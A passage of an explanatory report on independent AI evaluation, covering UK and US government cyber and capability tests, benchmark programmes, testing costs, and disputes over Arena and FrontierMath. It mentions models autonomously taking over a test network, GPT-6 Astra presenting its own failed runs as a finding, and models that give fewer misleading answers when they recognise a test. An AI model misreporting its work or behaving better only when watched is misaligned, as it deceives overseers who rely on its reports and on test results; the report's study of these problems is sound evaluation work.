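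AISI then built a harder network called Zero Energy, which had no planted route. Designing, building and securing it took five months, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers three OpenAI models:

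| Model | Runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models worked without human help, but the conditions favoured them. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

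GPT-5.6 Sol serves the same purpose as the law faculty's old snapshot, because its failures show that the network wasn't simply easy. If the setup error gave it the same head start, that error alone can't explain why the newer models succeeded.

The exact success rates are less certain. Even after 12 successes in 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate on this network could be as low as about 75%. GPT-6 Astra's record leaves out the runs that didn't finish. This makes little difference if a technical fault stopped them, but it overstates the model's success rate if the model was making no progress.

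Models saturated Zero Energy as a pass-or-fail test the first time AISI used it. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The two successful models can still be compared on time and cost, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed about 60% less of each. These measures don't assess how either model would perform against people trying to stop it, so the obvious next test is a network with active defenders.

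AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, before OpenAI released it, and published the results on December 1, about two weeks after the release. The results supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for both newer models' cyber capability. Constantin reports that the National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

### The US centre and successive Chinese models

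The American counterpart, part of NIST, began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. NIST now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In September 2026, an executive order directed federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* that November.

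The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of abilities that may threaten national security. It works with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. It also has a duty to compare American systems with those of adversaries, and its evaluations of Chinese models now form a series:

| Model | Evaluated | Main finding |
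|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek models | 2025 | Behind US models in performance, cost, security and adoption |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | The most capable Chinese model at its release |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About eight months behind the leading US models |
| GLM-5.2 | June and July 2026 | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was about six months older |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026, with the UK | Better than GLM-5.2 at cyber tasks, well below the best US models |

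CAISI puts models on a common scale using a method based on item response theory. A 400-point rise multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would turn a 50% chance into a 91% chance. CAISI can then look for when American models reached a Chinese model's level and express the gap in months.

A gap in months is easier to understand than a gap in points, but it depends on how fast the leaders are improving. A Chinese model that is 160 points behind is eight months behind if American models gain 20 points a month, but only four months behind if they gain 40. A shrinking gap in months therefore doesn't prove that the Chinese model is catching up.

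In July 2026, the UK's AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. But AISI also found that the leading models had been improving faster than before, which would shorten the gap in months even if the difference in ability had not changed.

Three organisations nonetheless arrived at similar estimates. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put that model's cyber capabilities level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI's October estimate of the gap between the best open and closed models was six to seven months. The estimates cover different models and dates, so they needn't agree exactly, but roughly half a year is a fair summary of all three.

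Repeating the evaluations also revealed a change in cost. In 2025, NIST said that the DeepSeek models were behind American ones on cost as well as performance. dig.watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported that by 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. The comparison was demanding because CAISI had picked GPT-5.4 mini as the most cost-competitive American model. But the two evaluations used different reference models, so they can't show how much DeepSeek's position improved.

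Reports published sooner after a model's release cover less. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the model's release on June 16 and published it on July 17. The assessment covered general ability, safeguards and security, and NIST lists the developer's reported results among the sources. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out one week after the model's release, before anyone could download the weights. Because of how the developer hosted the model, the two institutes could run only some of their cyber tests. They had to estimate its overall cyber capability from one benchmark of 41 tasks, which widened the margin of error.

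Kimi K3 scored 32% on that benchmark, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. With only 41 tasks, an 8-point difference alone is weak evidence. But Kimi K3 also got further into The Last Ones, averaging 17 steps to GLM-5.2's 11, and solved the network once in ten attempts. The American models had averaged 28.5 steps, but the institutes had switched off their safeguards, so a buyer would need a different test to learn how the public versions behave.

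Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation as evidence that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. According to NIST, CAISI also has an agreement with the General Services Administration to support evaluation when federal agencies buy AI. An agency choosing a model needs results for its own tasks, not just the overall ranking that an official can quote.

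### ARIA's three layers

NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme tests applications in use. NIST announced it in 2024 and began with a pilot that tested three kinds of application. One had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, another planned meals, and the third gave travel advice.

Each application goes through three layers of testing. In model testing, evaluators ask it prepared questions to see whether it does what its developer promised. In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it much as ordinary customers would. Assessors then examine the conversations, and NIST combines their judgements with users' views.

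The layers can produce different results for the same application. Suppose the television guide gives away a plot in 1% of its replies. It would probably make at most one or two errors in a model test of 50 separate questions, and pass. But if the errors are independent, about 40% of users who each receive 50 replies would see at least one spoiler. Red teaming might find a request that produces a spoiler every time, and field testing would show whether anyone makes that request.

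ARIA comes closer than most government programmes to the mixed panel described earlier, because evaluators, attackers and users each contribute a different kind of evidence. But organising them is slow, and a single pilot can't show whether an application has improved. To find that out, NIST would have to repeat all three kinds of testing with similar users and tasks.

NIST has also asked for comments, by February 22, 2027, on a draft about measuring "uplift", which is how much better people do a task with AI than without it. Uplift can change as users become more skilled, even if the model stays the same.

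### Joint tests in several languages

The international network of government evaluators, whose advice on rubrics and markers appeared earlier, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members test the same models together and compare methods, more to learn how to test models than to rank them.

In an exercise it reported in 2025, the network tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts, then had both people and a model assess the replies. The prompts tested the models' safeguards, for example with requests for private information or help with a crime.

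The safeguards did not work equally well in every language or for every type of harm. The model judge's reliability also varied between languages, so a difference in score could come from the model under test or from the judge. Hu and colleagues had the same problem with their four panels of clinicians. The network concluded that evaluators need human checks in each language and clearer instructions for the checkers.

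Literal translation caused problems too. A request that names an American government programme may be realistic in English but odd in Telugu, and that could change how a model answers. Replacing the programme with a local one makes the request more natural, but the two versions are then no longer exactly the same question. Testers can keep a core of directly translated prompts and report the adapted ones separately.

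Another exercise in July 2025 covered AI agents, including how they handle sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats. AISI reports that members met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on common practices. The subject has changed from one exercise to the next, which has helped the institutes improve their methods but has not produced a continuous record of any model's performance.

### What European and American rules require

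The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out a voluntary way to meet these duties. Its chapter on safety and security applies to models that could pose "systemic risk", such as making large cyberattacks easier to carry out.

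Companies that sign this chapter agree to test a model throughout its life. During development they run lighter tests at trigger points they set, such as a certain amount of training computation, and before release they carry out a full risk assessment. After release they must update their report to the EU's AI Office if they have reason to think its conclusions no longer hold. For their most capable models they must update it at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model's capabilities and use haven't changed.

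Language models can improve a lot in six months, as the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores showed, so the duty to report important changes sooner matters more than the regular deadline. But that duty depends on the company noticing the changes, and OpenAI and Anthropic both missed faults in their own products that users had already found.

The code also calls for qualified outside evaluators, unless the company can show that its model is as safe as one already assessed or can't find a suitable evaluator after a proper search. Evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, so a team testing a model's biological knowledge should include someone who knows biology. The code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. AISI's four days with GPT-6.2 Astra were enough for 12 runs on one network, but would leave little time to design and check a new test.

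In the United States, the equivalent promises are newer and much less detailed. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The agreement carries out part of the voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September.

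Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Until then, it is unclear what the auditors will check. In an audit of controls, an auditor could confirm that a company has a procedure for testing its models without testing any of them. To support repeated assessment, the standards will have to specify whether auditors can run their own tests and how soon they must repeat them after a model changes.

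### HELM and the EvalEval Coalition

Stanford researchers introduced HELM in November 2022 as a "living" benchmark, meaning they would keep adding tasks, measures and models. At the time, developers tended to choose their own tests, so two models often had few results in common. By the researchers' count, a typical model had previously been tested on only 17.9% of HELM's core tasks. They tested 30 models under the same conditions and raised the figure to 96%.

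HELM measured more than accuracy. For example, it checked whether a model's confidence matched how often it was right, and whether small changes to a question affected its answer. These measurements showed that the most accurate model was not necessarily the best in other ways.

The team kept HELM current mostly by starting new leaderboards, including HELM Lite in 2023 and HELM Capabilities in 2025, each with a different selection of tests. HELM Lite ranked models mainly by win rate, as MedHELM does, while HELM Capabilities used average scores. Readers can compare models within one leaderboard, but the series has no single scale from 2022 onwards. New evaluations stopped in June 2026. The old results are still useful as a record, but they can't show how current models perform.

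The EvalEval Coalition works on the methods and records that other testers use. Its members come from universities, companies and nonprofits, and its hosts include Hugging Face and the University of Edinburgh. The study of sixty benchmarks by Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues came out of this collaboration.

One of its projects, Every Eval Ever, offers a common format for recording results together with the settings that produced them. Such a record might have shown why Anthropic and Epoch AI got scores 10 points apart for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA-Diamond. Testers can also look up an old result instead of paying to run the model again. A shared format can't correct a bad test, and it works only if testers fill in the details.

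### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Besides maintaining its capability index, Epoch AI reviews other people's benchmarks. As of October 2026, it had recently reviewed eight, rating one as verified and three as flawed. There was too little information to judge the other four.

Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to mark, so Epoch AI's staff also tested models on their own jobs. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) described the first round in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They gave six models 11 tasks from work such as graphic design, data analysis and planning research. The models had to find the relevant background and use tools, as an employee would.

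People marked the results against a rubric of the standards Epoch AI applies to its employees. A model's score was the share of criteria its work met, and 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, but all their work would still have needed revision or been rejected.

The rubric helped the staff see where the work went wrong. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their token limit too low. As a result, 22% of the runs produced no answer, and GPT-6 Astra presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An automatic check that the experiment had run and the report was complete might have passed this work. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a chart too crowded to read easily.

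The second round came less than a month later, after Anthropic and OpenAI had released new models. Hong again tested six models, and none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie at the top of Epoch AI's index.

A model can score 82% on average and still fail every task if it is held to the standard of an employee, who has to get all the important parts right. If a task has ten criteria, and a model meets each one 82% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will meet all ten on only about 14% of attempts. If it meets each one 65% of the time, it will meet all ten on about 1%. These figures are only illustrations, because real mistakes tend to occur together.

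The 17-point gap is large, but a few tasks can strongly affect it. If the second round also had 11 tasks, and the gap between the two models typically varied by about 25 points from task to task, the average gap would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. Fable 5.2 would then probably be better at this kind of work, but its true lead could be only a few points. The result also comes from one organisation's work, and a company that mainly needs well-defined programming might find little difference between the models.

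Anthropic's leading score rose from 65% to 82% between rounds while OpenAI's stayed at 65%, but the rounds are hard to compare because the team changes the test as models improve. It had already removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. Removing tasks that models have mastered lowers their average scores, as with the CritPt physics questions. Epoch AI could keep the rounds comparable by continuing to count mastered tasks and reporting them separately.

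The models came closest to professional work when the task was well defined. Two Claude models analysed a data centre to the standard of a paid contractor, but not to that of an employee. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so Epoch AI could not safely have replaced its human markers with the models it was testing.

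## What does a standing programme cost, and can it stay independent?

A test that software can mark may cost less than $100 to repeat. When people have to mark the answers, their time is often the largest expense. A programme that can't afford to pay them may take money from the companies whose models it tests.

### Running the models

The cheapest tests ask for a single written reply. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese test of medical advice, all the answers from five commercial models cost $16.30. The team spent $60 on commercial models in total, including those that marked answers. Agents cost more because they may take dozens of steps on each task. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), which tests agents on websites, running one agent on 300 tasks cost from $166 to about $800. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects prices for other tests, some far higher.

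| Test | What the money paid for | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| *JHealthBench-L* | Answers from five commercial models, plus marking | $60 |
| *WebArena-Pro* | One agent on 300 web tasks | $166 to about $800 |
| GAIA | One agent on general assistant tasks | $8 to $2,829 |
| PaperBench | One agent replicating 20 research papers | About $9,500 |
| *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* | Nine models on nine benchmarks, once each | About $40,000 |

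Running everything on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times, to see how much the results vary, would cost about $320,000. Spending more on an agent doesn't reliably improve its score. On one set of web tasks, an agent that cost $1,577 to run got 40% right, while another that cost $171 got 42% right.

The price of a given level of ability keeps falling, but *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the overall cost of benchmarking was rising. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* put the cost of running the Artificial Analysis index at $1,498 for Claude Opus 4.5. About half a year later, The Decoder reported $9,940 for Claude Fable 5. Changes to the index may explain part of the increase. But Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that Claude Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5. Anthropic had cut one of its prices, but the new model wrote about 1.7 times as much.

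Testers can save money by asking fewer questions. According to Hugging Face, researchers cut the computing needed for HELM by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. For tests of agents, the best published reduction is a factor of 2 to 3.5. But a test with enough questions to rank models may not have enough to detect drift.

### Marking the answers

Suppose a panel marks 500 answers in each round, 100 from each of five assistants. Two experts mark every answer and spend ten minutes on it:

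$$\frac{500\times2\times10}{60}\approx167\text{ hours}$$

A round costs about $16,700 at $100 an hour, the rate that *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) uses for clinicians. Monthly rounds would take 2,000 hours a year, more than one full-time job, and cost $200,000. Each expert on a panel of 20 would have to give about eight hours a month.

The ten-minute figure is an assumption, and real marking times vary widely. Doctors who rated answers for *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Bangla, received 5 taka per rating. They earned 360 to 450 taka an hour on average, so a rating probably took about 45 seconds. In *GDPval* (2025), experts compared pieces of professional work, such as a model's report and a person's, and *Counting the Bandages* (2026) puts the time for one comparison at 109 minutes.

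| What the experts mark | Time per mark | Hours per round | Yearly cost of monthly rounds at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual answers | 1 minute | 17 | $20,000 |
| Advice or explanations | 10 minutes | 167 | $200,000 |
| Professional work | 109 minutes | 1,817 | $2.2 million |

These figures leave out the coordinator, the statistician and the cost of new questions. The plan for JHealthBench-L allowed an hour of physicians' time for each case, half for writing and half for two reviewers. At that rate, replacing 25 of the panel's 100 questions would add 25 hours to each round. A model can help look for faulty questions for about $0.60 each, according to *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026).

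Monthly marking by experts is probably poor value for most programmes. With 100 questions, an assistant that scores 80% has a standard error of 4 points, so much of the change the panel measured from month to month would be noise. Quarterly rounds would cost about $67,000 a year, and cheap automatic tests could detect sudden failures in between. Model judges could reduce the cost further on criteria where their marks match the experts'.

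Timing people on long tasks is expensive too. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time horizon, drew on more than 800 attempts by skilled people, totalling 2,529 hours. At $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed for programmers in a later study, that work would cost about $380,000. In the later study, METR also allowed up to $10,000 for each of six models on a single long task, The Decoder reported. The human times can be reused in later rounds until the tasks become too easy for the models.

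### Why programmes end or fall behind

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard ranked openly available models, including many from small developers. In February 2025, the company found that its marking program had rejected correct mathematics answers because of their formatting. According to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, the company re-marked 3,751 submissions, and some models moved more than 200 places.

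A month later, burtenshaw announced on Hugging Face's site that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead" and recommended several specialised ones. In the same post, burtenshaw said that sharing the work was more sustainable than relying on one company to evaluate every model. One user objected that independent developers no longer had a common ranking, and suggested changing the questions every few months and charging for large models. The post did not attribute the closure to cost or to the marking fault, so this case doesn't establish why a popular programme ended.

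The Allen Institute for AI announced that its *Leaderboards* would stop taking submissions in May 2025 and keep only past results. HELM stopped adding evaluations in June 2026. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard had paused tests of new models by April 2026 so that its team could work on reliability. In all three cases the old results could stay online, where readers may mistake them for current ones.

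Standing programmes can fall behind because they don't have enough time. Some testers told Axios that developers now give them days instead of weeks with a new model (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). They often share one connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit.

Harder questions can also be expensive. A company asked the testing firm EquiStamp for a cyber security test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive said that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

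### Who pays for the programmes that last

Public money and donated work support TREC and CASP, which have both run for decades. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that publicly funded institutes should test AI and be legally protected from developers' influence.

Arena started in 2023 as an academic project and has survived by becoming a business. Roof and Drew reported in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* that it had raised $150 million and that its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft. By June 2026, it was selling evaluations at a rate of $100 million a year, according to The Next Web (2026). Customers pay for what they use, so that income could fall quickly. Some of it also comes from companies whose models Arena ranks.

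This kind of overlap is common. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 reports on their own models. The developers had run 68% of these evaluations themselves. The same few outside testers appeared repeatedly, and some had received money from the developers they helped to evaluate. Such payments give a tester income it could lose, though they don't prove that a result is biased.

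### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute about influence concerns Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million Arena comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that companies could enter several unreleased versions of a model under false names, see the scores, and publish only the version they preferred. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 such versions on the main leaderboard and Google tested 10. The researchers saw none from academic laboratories.

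Choosing the best of several scores favours lucky ones. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models ranked between the two entries. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but noise is exactly what a company can exploit if it may enter many times. If $N$ equally good versions have scores with standard error $\sigma$, the best score will on average be too high by

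$$c_N\,\sigma$$

where $c_N$ is about 0.56 for two versions, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. The published margins imply a $\sigma$ of about 11 points, so the best of 27 equally good versions would gain about 22 points by luck. Arena's own estimate is 11 points for 50 versions after 3,000 votes, which implies a $\sigma$ of about 5 and a gain of 10 points for 27. Either gain could move a model several places in a crowded part of the table.

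Both estimates are well below the 100-point figure that drew the most attention. That figure came from a simulation, and the paper reports the result inconsistently, as 100 points for 10 versions in one place and 50 points for 20 in another. Arena rightly objected that the size of the gain depended on how much the researchers had assumed the versions would vary.

Arena also argued that the bias disappears as new votes come in. New votes do remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but not the advantage of choosing the version that Arena's voters prefer. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions, the scores were 38 points apart. Arena considers it a benefit that developers can find their best model this way, but the best model for its voters may not be the best for other users.

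Meta's Llama 4 showed the problem. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference." Arena then added the downloadable version.

The two sides also disagreed about who gets the data from users' conversations. Singh and colleagues estimated that 20.4% of this data went to OpenAI, 19.2% to Google and only 8.9% to fully open-source models. Arena put the share for open models at 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about the definition of "open". If models with downloadable weights count as open, the researchers' own figures add up to 38.6%.

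This data can help a developer. When Singh and colleagues trained a model partly on Arena conversations, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. But ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show how far a model would rise on Arena itself.

Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that one of their models appeared in few battles.

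### What Arena changed

The first new rules came within weeks, in May 2025, when LMArena (2025), as Arena then called itself, began marking some scores as provisional. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, the released model's score stayed provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. Arena now treats any score as preliminary if it includes votes from before the model's release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) also requires a company that launches a model early on the site to confirm in writing that the public will get the same one. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can be tested again.

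Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its current rules, meets only some of the researchers' five recommendations:

| Recommendation | Current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those from private tests | Arena sends private results only to the developer |
| Limit the number of private versions | Companies may test several, with no stated limit |
| Retire open and closed models in equal proportions | No such rule |
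| Choose models for battles fairly | Usually equal chances, with exceptions that the scoring corrects for |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

The changes deal fairly well with lucky scores but still allow private selection. Arena has also become less open in one respect. In 2025 it promised to release all the votes behind the leaderboard, but its current rules mention only "a fraction of the data".

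### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. When OpenAI unveiled its o3 model, it reported a score of about 25%, compared with less than 2% for earlier models, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch AI disclosed only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. The LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained that mathematicians had written problems without knowing this.

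Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reports that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and had the solutions to all except a planned set of 50. Epoch AI needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. The contract would have let it tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and Epoch AI admitted that it should have done so more systematically.

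Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and Epoch AI said the company had verbally agreed not to. But an outsider couldn't check whether it kept that promise. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it before testing the model on the withheld problems.

The 50 withheld solutions are useful for checking a large claim. A model that can solve 25% of such problems should get 12 or 13 right, while one that can solve 2% should get about one. A smaller leak would be harder to detect, because a score of 25% on 50 problems has a standard error of 6 points.

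Epoch AI also promised to disclose, from the start of future projects, who the sponsors are and what data they can access. Disclosure addresses the secrecy but not the unequal access. OpenAI could still study 250 problems and their solutions, and Epoch AI could not show them to a competitor without OpenAI's written permission.

### When a model recognises a test

Some models can tell a test from ordinary use. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that this makes it hard to know how a model would behave when nobody is testing it. The problem is most serious for behaviour that a model can easily change, such as whether it admits uncertainty. Solving a hard problem without cheating shows that a model has the ability, but a model that fails may have been able to do better.

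Recognising tests can also create a false trend. Suppose an assistant gives misleading answers 8% of the time in ordinary use but only 2% of the time when it recognises a test. If it recognises a quarter of the test questions in one round and three-quarters in the next, the measured rate will fall from 6.5% to 3.5%, although the rate in ordinary use is still 8%. Assessors should therefore compare test results with a sample of real conversations, where users have agreed to this, before reporting that behaviour has improved.

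### What evidence supports the remedies?

CASP, which uses unpublished structures, provides the best evidence that keeping tasks secret until the round works. Many AI benchmarks don't try this. Hugging Face cites a review of 17 agent benchmarks in which seven had no withheld tasks and five more withheld the wrong kind. But outsiders can't check secret questions for errors. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on evaluators who hide all or part of their method. Publishing retired questions would reduce those risks.

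Assessors can register their method before testing by publishing which models they will test, how many attempts each will get and how they will score the answers, and by committing to publish every result. Arena does part of this by refusing to pause or stop a test of a public model once it has begun. Nobody appears to have measured how much registration changes the published scores of language models. The case for it rests on the harm that selective publication can do, which the Arena dispute shows fairly clearly.

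**Guaranteeing access by law.** Developers usually decide who may test an unreleased model. Chan told Axios that testers therefore "have to stay on their good side." *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) says that researchers who investigate a model risk losing access or facing legal threats. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), clear access rights make developers less likely to restrict a review once it has begun. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes legally requiring developers to share information and allowing testers to report that they had too little evidence. A company then could not pass by withholding evidence.

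These proposals are reasonable, but there is little evidence yet about how such laws work in practice. The laws would also leave other pressures in place, since a government that guarantees access may itself want a particular result, and political conflicts of interest are harder to identify than financial ones.

Some direct evidence on using several testers comes from language models. Epoch AI's GPQA-Diamond result for a Claude model drew attention to unreported settings, and separate estimates of the gap between open and closed models roughly agreed.

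Separate testers are less independent than they seem if they rely on the same funders or fear losing access to the same companies. The AI Evaluator Forum, which testing organisations set up in December 2025 (*Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026), has tried to address this by proposing minimum conditions. These cover access to models, pay that depends on the result, and when testers should withdraw because of a conflict of interest (*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, 2026). The testers wrote the conditions, so someone else would have to check that they follow them.

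Hugging Face complains that developers, academics, auditors and journalists all pay to run the same tests. Sharing complete logs would avoid much of this duplication, but an independent check requires some repetition. A second tester could rerun a random tenth of the tasks, which would cost about $4,000 for an evaluation the size of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.
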